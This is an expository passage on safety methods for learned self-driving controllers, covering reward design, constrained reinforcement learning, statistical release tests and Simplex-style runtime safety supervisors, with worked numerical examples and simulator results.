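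| Does the publication fully describe the reward and the learning task? | Yes for 1 of 10 |

Suppose a learning driver earns a reward of 1 per kilometre and loses $C$ if it crashes. On a 10 km journey, it scores 10 for finishing, $5 - C$ for crashing halfway, and 0 for staying parked. If $C$ is below 5, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked. If $C$ is 100, driving and parking score the same on average when the car crashes once every 100 km, because the reward for 100 km of progress offsets the penalty for one crash.

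Under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving and parking scored equally at a crash rate 2,000 times as high as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. With a reward of 1 per mile, the penalty for a fatal crash would have to be about 92 million for driving and parking to score equally at the human fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

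These figures show how badly a car could drive before it would earn more reward by staying parked. They are not predictions of how often the trained cars would crash, because a learner that can make the same progress without crashing still scores higher by doing so.

Shaping does harm in less obvious ways. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Another encouraged the car to stay near the centre of a racing track. Its designers reported that the car always tried to return there and so missed the best line.

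Trial and error in designing the reward matters most for retraining. The researchers had adjusted the reward's weights until the learner behaved well with a particular algorithm and amount of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that the final training run is often longer than the trials, and nobody has examined how the same reward then affects the learner's behavior. The same uncertainty would apply if a company retrained a larger network for longer. The new version may find a loophole in the reward that the old one was not good enough to exploit.

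*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers still pay too little attention to the design of rewards, though most of the publications it covers date from before 2021. It adds that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road, so one set of reward weights may not suit them all.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning takes safety out of the reward and measures it as a separate cost. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, for example the number of seconds per trip that the car spends closer to the vehicle ahead than its stopping distance. Training then looks for

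$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

An engineer can derive the limit $d$ from a safety requirement and compare test results with it directly. This is hardly possible with a reward that trades metres against crashes.

The usual way to solve this, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of motion planning for cars, is to turn the limit back into a penalty whose weight the algorithm adjusts:

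$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it by

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

with a step size $\alpha$. If the limit is 2 seconds, the current policy averages 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.3. It keeps rising until the policy meets the limit, and it falls when the policy has room to spare.

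The multiplier reacts only after a violation. In the experiments by Achiam and colleagues, the four-legged robot kept to its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th round. The quantity being limited then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the reward. On simulated toy cars, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a violation rate of 89.77% for one method of this type on one task and 46.73% on another, with large differences between runs.

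Violations during training harm nobody if the training takes place in a simulator. But the method guarantees only that the policy will meet the limit once training has settled, so engineers who stop before then may choose a version saved during a spike in violations.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy to stay close to the limit. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, estimates what an update would do to both reward and cost. It has to estimate these because, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, nobody can calculate a different policy's exact return from trips driven by the current one. The estimates are good only for small changes, so the algorithm considers only policies whose choices differ from the current policy's by at most $\delta$ on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a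 standard way to compare two probability distributions. From the policies whose estimated cost is within the limit, it then picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

The researchers proved how far the true cost can exceed the limit after such an update:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest difference, in any state, between the expected cost of following the new policy for one step and that of following the old one throughout. A smaller $\delta$ tightens the guarantee but slows learning.

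The guarantee is very weak with ordinary settings. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon_C = 0.1$ and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the fraction is 140. But a car that is unsafe at every step has a total discounted cost of only 100, so the bound rules nothing out. To reduce the fraction to 1, the designer would have to make $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues knew that strictly guaranteed updates would be too small to be practical, and presented the algorithm as an approximation.

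In tests, the algorithm kept the cost much closer to the limit than the bound guarantees. With three simulated robots, the cost stayed near the limit throughout training, and in the simplest tasks it followed the limit almost exactly. This was partly because, in most tasks, the algorithm added a safety margin by also counting the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state as a cost. If an update still went wrong, the next one could ignore the reward and only reduce the cost.

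### What an average allows

Both methods limit only an average, so they can allow rare but severe violations. Suppose the limit is 0.01 per trip. One policy brakes a little late on one trip in 100, and each late braking counts as 1. Another has a violent crash on one trip in 10,000, and each crash counts as 100. Both average 0.01, so the algorithm treats them as equally safe. If the designer counts every violation as 1, whatever its severity, the second policy appears 100 times safer.

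The average also combines different situations. If one trip in 1,000 involves a stopped school bus, a car that illegally passes every such bus has an average cost of 0.001, a tenth of the limit. As with the two pedestrian detectors, a better average after retraining could hide such a fault.

One remedy is to give each state its own multiplier, $\lambda(s)$, which *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes as an answer to limits that apply only to whole trips on average. Passing a school bus could then carry a large penalty even if buses rarely appear. But the algorithm has to learn that penalty from few examples, and it still limits the expected cost in each state, not the worst outcome. The designer could also set a separate limit for each known danger, such as passing a school bus, but this doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

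### Testing a policy before release

Engineers can also let the learner propose any policy and release it only if it passes a statistical test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method of this kind, known as safe policy improvement. The developer sets a minimum average return $\rho_-$ and an acceptable probability of error $\delta$ (unrelated to the $\delta$ in the previous algorithm). The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded trips as a training set to choose one candidate policy. From the other trips, it calculates a lower bound on the candidate's average return that holds with probability $1-\delta$. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, the algorithm releases the candidate. Otherwise, it reports "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays. The algorithm tests only one candidate because each additional one would have another chance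 to pass by luck.

The recorded trips come from the old policy, and the candidate may never have driven. The algorithm therefore multiplies the return of each trip by

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

which is how much more likely the new policy was to make the same series of decisions. Over a long drive this product gets out of hand. If the new policy is 10% more likely to make each of 100 decisions, the trip counts nearly 14,000 times, and a few such trips can dominate the result. If the old policy never took some action, its trips contain no evidence about what that action leads to. A car whose software always makes the same choice in the same situation leaves many such gaps. For cars, then, the candidate would probably have to do some driving of its own, either in simulation or in a small part of the fleet.

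Suppose it does, and each trip scores 1 if there was no crash and 0 if there was. The strictest of the three bounds that Thomas and colleagues use starts from the average score and subtracts a term for variation between trips and also

$$\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of test trips and $c$, a cap on individual scores, is at least 1. With $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $8.6/m$. Even if no trip ends in a crash, the developer needs 8.6 million test trips to show that fewer than one trip in a million does. The $3/n$ rule from the discussion of test miles asks for 3 million.

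The other two bounds need less data, but they can fail badly on rare events. One assumes that the average score follows a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from how much scores vary between trips. After 50 trips without a crash, the scores don't vary, so this bound would put the crash rate at zero. The other repeatedly draws random samples from the recorded trips, so if none of those trips had a crash, none of the samples will include a crash either.

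Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid puzzle, Mountain Car (a standard exercise in which a weak car has to get up a hill) and the choice of advertisements for website visitors. In Mountain Car, the algorithm needed 900 recorded attempts to approve an improvement with the strict bound, but as few as 50 with the sampling bound. It wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the 5% allowed. None of these tasks involves a disaster that happens once in a million attempts.

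Safe here means that the average return is above the chosen minimum. If the return mixes progress with safety, a car that drives faster but crashes more often can pass the test, so a developer would need to apply the test to the safety part of the return alone. If the minimum is set to the old version's true performance, a new version that is exactly as good should pass at most 5% of the time, because the lower bound is meant to fall below the new version's true performance at least 95% of the time. To pass reliably, the new version has to be clearly better, or the developer has to lower the minimum slightly and tolerate a small loss in performance.

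The guarantee weakens with each release. The original paper bounded the chance of approving at least one bad policy at $2\delta$ over any number of releases. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ releases. With $\delta = 0.05$ and monthly updates, the bound for a year is 60%. To keep it at 5%, the developer must use a $\delta$ of about 0.4% for each release, which raises the number of trips needed from 8.6 million to 14.4 million. The strict form of the repeated algorithm also discards its test trips after each release. The researchers preferred a version that keeps them, but its full guarantee holds only until the policy first changes. Both versions assume that the streets stay the same, whereas Marko and colleagues expect them to change.

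### Recent results in driving simulators

Reinforcement learning from camera images takes a lot of computation, as *OPTED* (2026) points out, because the learner needs a great many steps and the computer has to draw new images for each one. In *CLEAR* (2026), Shi, Cai and colleagues at Qualcomm ran 64 copies of the CARLA driving simulator for about six days to collect 100 million steps. They started with a vision-language model that had learned to imitate expert driving, froze its image and language networks, and trained a small addition that corrects the planned path and speed. The reward increased with progress along the route and decreased for minor faults. Colliding or running a red light or stop sign brought a penalty and ended the drive.

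The model trained by imitation successfully completed none of the 36 long simulated routes in the longest6 v2 benchmark. After reinforcement learning, it successfully completed nine (25%), and the average share of a route it covered rose from 21% to 47%. It evidently learned something from the reward that it had not learned from imitation, but it still failed on three quarters of the routes, so it is far from safe.

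On Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes built around hazards, the baseline was much stronger. SimLingo, an imitation-trained system with the same underlying model as the smaller version of CLEAR, already succeeded on 67.3% of routes, and CLEAR reached 68.2%. The scores for separate skills, in per cent, were:

| Skill | SimLingo | CLEAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | 54.0 | 56.8 |
| Overtaking | 57.0 | 66.0 |
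| Emergency braking | 88.3 | 83.4 |
| Giving way | 53.3 | 69.0 |
| Traffic signs | 82.5 | 67.9 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 68.6 |

The mean went up, but performance on emergency braking and traffic signs got worse. The traffic-sign result is striking because the reward penalised running a stop sign as severely as the designers could, by ending the drive.

Shi and colleagues also tested the larger version on nuScenes, a collection of recorded real drives, where its planned paths had an average collision rate of 0.30. Other systems ranged from about 0.18 to 0.72. There is no figure for the same model before reinforcement learning, so the test does not show whether the penalty prevented collisions. As in log replay, the other traffic does not react to the car.

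*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which used an explicit constraint, had mixed results. In the MetaDrive simulator, it added a reward signal from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description in words. On scenarios drawn from the same pool as the training scenarios, the signal lowered the catastrophe rate by 12.2 percentage points in the hard setting but raised it in the easy one. The signal was meant to warn the learner before a collision, but on a separate simulated track no CLIP score rose beforehand, and the multiplier term had almost no measurable effect. The paper does not establish why the rate fell in the hard setting.

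*DRIVE* (2025) compared several methods on recorded traffic. Constrained policy optimisation had collision rates of 0.00% on one recording and 3.45% on another. A method labelled MDP, presumably the version without constraints, had rates of 0.00% and 3.28%, so the constraint made no useful difference to collisions on these recordings.

Carmakers are working on this too. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports substantially fewer collisions after reinforcement learning in a simulated world, with competitive driving efficiency. In *DriveReward* (2026), where a vision-language model supplies the reward, safety improved and efficiency fell slightly, as expected. Comparisons between papers need care because their test rules differ. For example, *CRAFT* (2026) uses a modified Bench2Drive that stops at the first collision and ignores contacts below 0.1 metres per second.

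### The next retraining

A developer can reuse the reward, the cost limits and the simulated scenarios for the next version, much as a safety case can keep its requirements when engineers retrain a detector. Training moves the new policy towards the same goals as the old one, but how close it gets depends on the data, the algorithm and chance, so the developer has to measure its violations again. The bound for constrained policy optimisation covers one small update in the training environment, so it does not replace this measurement. Only the release test of Thomas and colleagues gives a guarantee about the policy that goes into the car, and for rare crashes it needs millions of trips.

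The measurements can also go out of date even if the policy does not change. In a simulator, the position of every pedestrian is available, so the penalty can be calculated correctly. On the road, the policy acts on the output of the perception system. If engineers retrain the perception network to recognise people in face masks, the policy receives different inputs from those it was trained on, and its old violation rate may no longer apply.

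Finally, a penalty covers only the outcomes its designers specified. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 cases in the autumn, and the company reported no collisions. A reward that penalised only collisions would not have penalised any of these cases.

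## How does a safety supervisor keep a changing component within limits?

Marko and colleagues' other idea, the safety supervisor, lets the component learn but overrides it when it is about to break a safety requirement. The supervisor consists of a monitor, a switching rule and a simpler, separately verified fallback controller, which takes over when the supervisor intervenes. Under certain conditions, engineers don't need to know anything about the component to prove that the vehicle stays safe, so the proof still holds after retraining.

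### An architecture for upgrades

Engineers developed the safety supervisor long before cars had machine-learned planners. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a better way to run a process. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control software had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

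Many critical systems run the same program on several computers and act on the majority's output, but this does not solve the problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the upgrade has no effect, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new program makes the whole system fail. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

The Simplex architecture pairs a new controller with a simple, trusted one, and switches to the trusted one if the new one puts the system in danger. The trusted controller can behave differently from the new one, and perform worse, as long as it meets the safety requirements. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated this on a machine used in semiconductor manufacturing, where the method allows upgrades while the machine is running. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex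 more generally as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of the first and gaining the features of the second.

In a car, the untrusted controller could be a learned planner and the trusted one a program that brakes the car within its lane. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) repeats a comparison with a driving instructor's car, where the student may drive as long as the instructor has a second set of controls and can intervene in time. Retraining the planner then counts as upgrading the untrusted controller, and *S3A* (2012), a paper on the security of such systems, lists such upgrades among the changes that Simplex can support safely.

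### Recoverable states

The supervisor has to act before harm becomes unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s². It needs at least 33 metres to stop, so if the supervisor only starts braking when the wall is 30 metres away, the car cannot stop in time.

The solution is to define a set $R$ of recoverable states, from which the fallback controller can still avoid harm. This set has two properties:

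- No state in $R$ is unsafe.
- If the vehicle is in $R$ and the fallback controller acts for one cycle, the next state is also in $R$.

In each cycle, the supervisor calculates the state that the component's proposed action would lead to. If that state is in $R$, the component may act. Otherwise the fallback controller acts.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule is safe. The vehicle starts in $R$. From any state in $R$, either the component acts, which the supervisor allows only if the next state is in $R$, or the fallback acts, which leads to a state in $R$ by definition. The vehicle therefore stays in $R$, which contains no unsafe states.

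The proof does not use any fact about the component. It holds for a network that engineers retrained yesterday, for one that changed its parameters a moment ago, and for one that picks actions at random. (This is why researchers consider letting a vehicle learn while it drives at all.)

Miller and colleagues show that a supervisor can switch too late if it simulates the component's driving a little way ahead and switches only when the simulation ends in a collision. A one-second simulation at 20 m/s covers 20 metres, so the car that is 30 metres from the wall passes the test and then cannot stop in time. A longer simulation helps in this example, but for any length, there are systems in which harm becomes unavoidable before the simulation predicts it.

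A supervisor can also be too cautious. Always using the fallback controller would be safe, but it would make the component useless. The set $R$ depends on the fallback, so if the fallback can only brake, $R$ excludes every state in which the car would have to swerve. The supervisor will then keep the car out of those states even if the component would have steered around the obstacle safely.

Miller and colleagues tried to avoid needless interventions by training the switching rule itself with reinforcement learning. The rule earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the untrusted controller drives, and a penalty for entering an unsafe state. They proved that the best rule is safe, provided a safe rule exists, if the penalty is

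$$\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $n$ is the number of possible states. In practice they replaced $n$ with the length of a simulated run. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500. If chance affects what happens next, the formula also divides by the probability of the least likely sequence of $n$ steps, which can make the penalty astronomically large.

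In simulations of cars and aircraft, the learned rule caused no violations, while look-ahead rules sometimes did. The learned rule also often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than the look-ahead rules did. But the theorem applies to the best possible rule, which training may not find. The learned rule was a neural network with more than 500,000 parameters, so using it in a car would bring back the problem of verifying a network.

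### A braking example

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Its fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. The stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}}(20) = 20\times0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2\times6} \approx 43.3 \text{ metres}$$

A state is recoverable if the gap to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance at the current speed. (Strictly, the state must also include how much of the delay has already passed.)

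The supervisor cannot wait until the gap is 43.3 metres, because the component drives for another cycle before the next check. Suppose a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the component may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In one cycle the car travels 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The supervisor therefore has to switch when the gap falls below about 46.1 metres:

$$2.01 + 44.10 \approx 46.1 \text{ metres}$$

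*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique, in which designers shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on the length of a cycle and how fast the state can change. The margin here is 2.8 metres. If the supervisor checked only once a second, it would have to switch at 72.3 metres. The supervisor can let the vehicle get closer before switching if it checks the action the component proposes, since the vehicle needs less room when the component is braking than when it is accelerating.

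Now suppose the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², so it needs 76.7 metres to stop. A supervisor designed for 6 m/s² will switch 46.1 metres from the obstacle, and the car will hit it at about 13.5 m/s (49 km/h). The proof is correct only for a car that can brake at 6 m/s². Engineers could design the supervisor for 3 m/s² in all conditions, but it would then intervene at 80.1 metres on a dry road, where 46.1 metres is enough.

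The supervisor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it returned control as soon as the component's next action passed the check, the car might alternate between the two controllers several times a second. Musau and colleagues' supervisor therefore waits until the component has proposed safe actions for 30 cycles, or 1.5 seconds.

### Correcting single actions

Simplex hands control to a different controller. Other methods keep the component in charge and correct an action only when necessary.

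A shield enforces logical rules, such as "never enter the junction on a red light". Engineers model driving as a game with a finite number of states, in which the surroundings may make the worst move that the model permits. A computer solves this game in advance and lists the actions in each state that leave the vehicle a way to stay safe. On the road, the shield replaces any proposed action that is not on the list for the current state. It can allow more actions than a Simplex supervisor whose fallback only brakes, because it accounts for every way of staying safe, including steering. But Miller and colleagues point out that solving the game requires a model of the system and can take a lot of computation. A model of four quantities with 100 possible values each already has 100 million states.

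A control barrier function measures how much safety margin is left. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. The filter allows only actions for which

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number chosen by the designer. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. From the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the component's proposal.

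For the car approaching an obstacle, let $h = g - v^2/(2a)$, where $g$ is the gap, $v$ the speed and $a$ the strongest braking. This leaves out the brake delay for simplicity. The condition then limits the car's acceleration $u$ to

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and $a = 6$ m/s², a car at 20 m/s may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² when the gap is 60 metres. At the same speed, it may not accelerate at all at 53.3 metres, must brake at 3 m/s² at 43.3 metres, and must brake at the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 metres. A Simplex supervisor for the same car, also without the delay, would not intervene until the gap fell to 36 metres, and would then brake fully. The barrier function intervenes more gradually but begins to restrict the component much earlier.

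Finding a suitable $h$ can be difficult, especially when engineers do not know the unsafe areas in advance. Safety filters can also chatter, meaning they alternate rapidly between corrections. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives this as one reason to prefer Simplex.

In every cycle, a predictive safety filter searches for a complete plan that obeys all the safety limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still in a suitable place. The plan has to begin with the component's proposed action, or one as close to it as possible. The car carries out the first step, and the filter searches again. If the filter finds no new plan in time, the car completes the previous one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the same kind of protection, in which the vehicle can return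 at any time to the last safe trajectory the system calculated. The drawback is that the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, often many times a second.

| Method | Test in each cycle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Can the fallback controller still keep the vehicle safe after this action? | Abrupt takeovers, some of them unnecessary |
| Shield | Does this action leave any way to stay safe? | Solving a game in advance for every state |
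| Control barrier function | Does the safety margin shrink slowly enough? | Finding the function; possible chattering |
| Predictive safety filter | Can a safe plan begin with this action? | Heavy computation while driving |

### Tests on small vehicles

Musau and colleagues tested a Simplex supervisor on one-tenth-scale cars, in simulation and on real hardware. The supervisor used reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing every state a system could reach. Twenty times a second, it calculated a chain of boxes covering everywhere the car could be over the next second if the current steering and speed command did not change. If any box touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the fallback controller took over. The researchers chose one second after measuring how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s.

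They tried three controllers in 12 simulated settings with different speeds, obstacles and numbers of opponents. Each controller drove for one minute five times in each setting, or 60 runs in all. One controller followed a fixed path, one steered towards the largest gap, and one was a neural network that had learned from camera images to imitate the path follower. Their results give the following totals:

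| Untrusted controller | Runs with a collision, no supervisor | Runs with a collision, supervisor on |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The supervisor prevented most of the network's collisions, but the gap follower had more collisions when supervised than when unsupervised. All ten of these collisions occurred at the lowest speed with two opponents. The fallback drove at no more than 0.3 m/s while the opponents drove at 0.5 m/s, so they may have run into it from behind.

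If the proof's conditions had held, the supervisor would have prevented all collisions, whichever controller it was watching. But the researchers had not formally verified the fallback, which was a slower version of the gap follower. The supervisor also looked only one second ahead and did not check whether the next state was recoverable. Its performance therefore depended on the controller and could change again after retraining. Looking much further ahead eliminated the remaining collisions, but the supervisor then used the fallback much more. Even with the one-second horizon, it labelled only 19% to 38% of the network's actions as safe at 1.5 m/s.

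The calculation ran fast enough on the small car's computer. It took about 10 milliseconds on average and exceeded the 25-millisecond limit in at most 0.03% of checks, or about one check every three minutes at 20 checks a second. A laptop that was also running the simulator exceeded the limit in nearly 3% of checks.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built supervisors for two other machines. The first was an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to balance upright. They approximated the recoverable states by an ellipsoid, the set of states $x$ for which $x^TPx < 1$, where $P$ is a matrix calculated from a model of the pendulum and its fallback controller. The supervisor switched to the fallback when $x^TPx$ reached 1 and returned control to the neural network when it fell below 0.1. When somebody pushed the pole hard, the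 network began to lose control, and the fallback brought the pole back.

The pendulum's control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles finished with only 24 microseconds to spare. To save time, the researchers checked whether the current state was recoverable, although the guarantee requires checking the next state. They argued that their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and in their experiments a single action never took the pendulum out of the true set. These reasons make the shortcut a reasonable engineering judgement, but they don't prove that the guarantee still holds.

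The second machine was a small rover that drove down a corridor, controlled by another neural network. Its supervisor used lidar to measure the distance to walls and obstacles, and divided the space around the rover into three zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person gave permission to continue.

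In a normal run, the supervisor never intervened. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the speed the network could request. The rover swerved from side to side, which it had not learned to avoid at that speed, and the supervisor slowed it several times. The rover reached the end of the corridor without a stop or a collision. In 3,000 measurements, every cycle finished on time.

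### A race car and production vehicles

Stahl's group at the Technical University of Munich designed a supervisor for a full-size autonomous race car. The group wanted a check that engineers could approve once and keep while they updated or replaced the planner, even if the planner learned while driving (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020, *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*).

In every step, the planner has to supply two trajectories, one to follow and an emergency one that ends at a standstill. The supervisor checks both. If either fails, the car follows the last emergency trajectory that passed. The car therefore always has a safe way to stop that the supervisor has already approved, provided that its assumptions about the road and the other cars still hold. (It also has to be acceptable for the car to stop there, which is not always true on a motorway.)

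Stahl and colleagues derived six requirements by examining every way the car interacts with its surroundings. The car must perceive all objects correctly, must not cause a collision, and must know where it is. The trajectory must stay within the limits of the tyres' grip and of the car itself and must follow the rules of the road or the race. Earlier supervisors often checked only for collisions, so they could approve a trajectory that would make the car skid.

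For collisions with moving vehicles, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas from researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$, may accelerate at $a_{\text{acc}}$ during its reaction time $\rho$, and then brakes at $a_r$. The front car brakes from $v_f$ at $a_f$. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and brake at 6 m/s², and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the minimum gap is 13.7 metres. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap increases to 22 metres. The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than the designers assumed.

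The researchers tested the supervisor in 32 simulated scenarios, with faults such as a planned path that led to a collision or a speed too high for the tyres. It classified all of them correctly. In one, another car overtook and cut in, and the gap fell below the minimum twice. The supervisor allowed this the first time because the other car was still slightly behind, and the race rules made that car responsible for avoiding a crash. The second time, it predicted the crash as intended. The supervisor never intervened on data recorded from a real race car driving safely.

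These results show that the checks work on problems the designers anticipated and do not cause false alarms in calm driving. They are weaker evidence about dangerous traffic, because the researchers chose a generous time window in which either answer counted as correct. The researchers did not test the supervisor with a planner that had changed through learning.

Waymo's commercial robotaxis have a related safeguard, an on-board layer that checks each trajectory. This check alone does not provide the Simplex guarantee, which also requires a fallback verified for every state in which the check might reject a trajectory. A supervisor also can enforce only the rules its designers gave it. Waymo's layer was presumably active when its cars entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. If so, the layer either had no rule against this or did not detect the closures.

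### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes that the supervisor always runs on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) requires the fallback controller and the switching logic to run correctly in every control cycle, so a fault in the learned component's software must not be able to slow them down. *S3A* describes putting the supervisor on a separate chip. Nesti and colleagues ran the supervisor and the learned component on one chip but used a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated sections, to reserve processors and memory for the supervisor. Their pendulum's monitor also checked whether the neural network's outputs were arriving on time and could switch to the fallback controller if they were late.

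The supervisor also needs a valid model of the vehicle. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so that the original supervisor no longer works. In a car, worn brakes or a burst tyre could have this effect, as a slippery road did in the braking example. Stahl and colleagues suggest always underestimating the available grip.

A supervisor that allows for every plausible error can leave the learned component almost unused. Musau and colleagues allowed for errors of different sizes in their model of the small car and recorded how often the supervisor let the camera network drive. With no allowance for error, the network drove 80% of the time. Allowing for errors of 25% reduced this to 56%, and errors of 45% to 38%. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the network drove only 1.6% of the time with an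 allowance of 45%.

The behaviour of other road users also has to stay within limits. Musau and colleagues assumed that other cars would keep their speed and direction for the next second. If a driver suddenly swerves across the road, a collision may be unavoidable whatever the supervisor does. Stahl and colleagues point out that a supervisor that allowed for every possible manoeuvre would never let the car overtake. They therefore define safety more narrowly, as not being part of the legal cause of an accident.

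Finally, the supervisor needs correct information about the surroundings. It can enforce the stopping distance only for obstacles that appear in its inputs, so if it relies on the same perception system as the component, it will miss the same obstacles. The guarantee therefore still holds after the planner is retrained, but it may not hold after the perception network is retrained, because that changes the supervisor's inputs. Stahl and colleagues assume correct perception and rely on information sent by other vehicles to provide it, which is easier on a race track than in a city.

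Nesti and colleagues avoided this problem on the rover by giving the supervisor only lidar data, which it processed without machine learning. But lidar is much less useful for rules that depend on what an object means. To apply the rule "Stay stopped while the school bus has its stop arm out", the supervisor has to recognise a school bus and its stop arm. It would also have to recognise a police officer's hand signals to check that the vehicle obeys them. For such rules, the supervisor would probably need a learned perception network, which could also miss things and would also need retraining.

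## Can a car learn safely while it drives?

The Simplex proof holds whatever parameters the supervised component has, so in principle the component could keep learning in traffic. Researchers want this because real tyres, motors and sensors never respond exactly like simulated ones, so a policy that drove well in a simulator may drive badly in the vehicle. Learning in the vehicle avoids this mismatch but loses most of the checks that come with offline retraining.

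### What online learning adds to the problem

Engineers can test an offline update on recordings, in simulation and in a few cars before it reaches passengers. Online learning leaves no time for these tests before each change takes effect. A controller that updates itself ten times a second drives with 36,000 untested sets of parameters in an hour. Engineers can test the learning algorithm in advance, but the networks it will produce depend on where the car goes and what it encounters. A reinforcement learner also has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which is harmless in a simulator but can cause harm on a road.

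A car that learns while driving trains on data from its own recent trips. After a month on dry motorways, nearly all its new examples show those conditions, and the network may forget how to handle a wet junction. Mixing in older examples helps, as it does in offline training, but someone has to choose them and the car needs room to store them.

Cars that learn separately also end up with different software. Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 robotaxis drove some two million miles a week in 2025, or about 650 miles per car. If each car had learned on its own, there would have been 3,000 versions of the software after a week. Even if the versions had then stopped changing, each would have been driven only about 650 miles in the following week, which is little evidence of its safety. A crash would reveal little about the other cars, and investigators would need a record of the car's parameters at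 the moment it happened. The company could avoid this by pooling the data and keeping one shared network, but then bad data from one car would affect all of them.

Other people can also influence what the car learns. Suppose a cruise control copies the following distances it observes in traffic. It starts with a gap of $x = 2$ seconds, and after each observed gap $g$ it updates

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + 0.02\,(g - x_{\text{old}})$$

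In this invented example, after observing 50 one-second gaps, the car has shortened its own gap to about 1.36 seconds. The other drivers may be impatient commuters, but somebody could also leave short gaps deliberately, or repeatedly step towards a car until it learns to brake for anyone at the kerb. People can plant misleading examples in offline training data too, but engineers have a chance to inspect that data and test the result before release.

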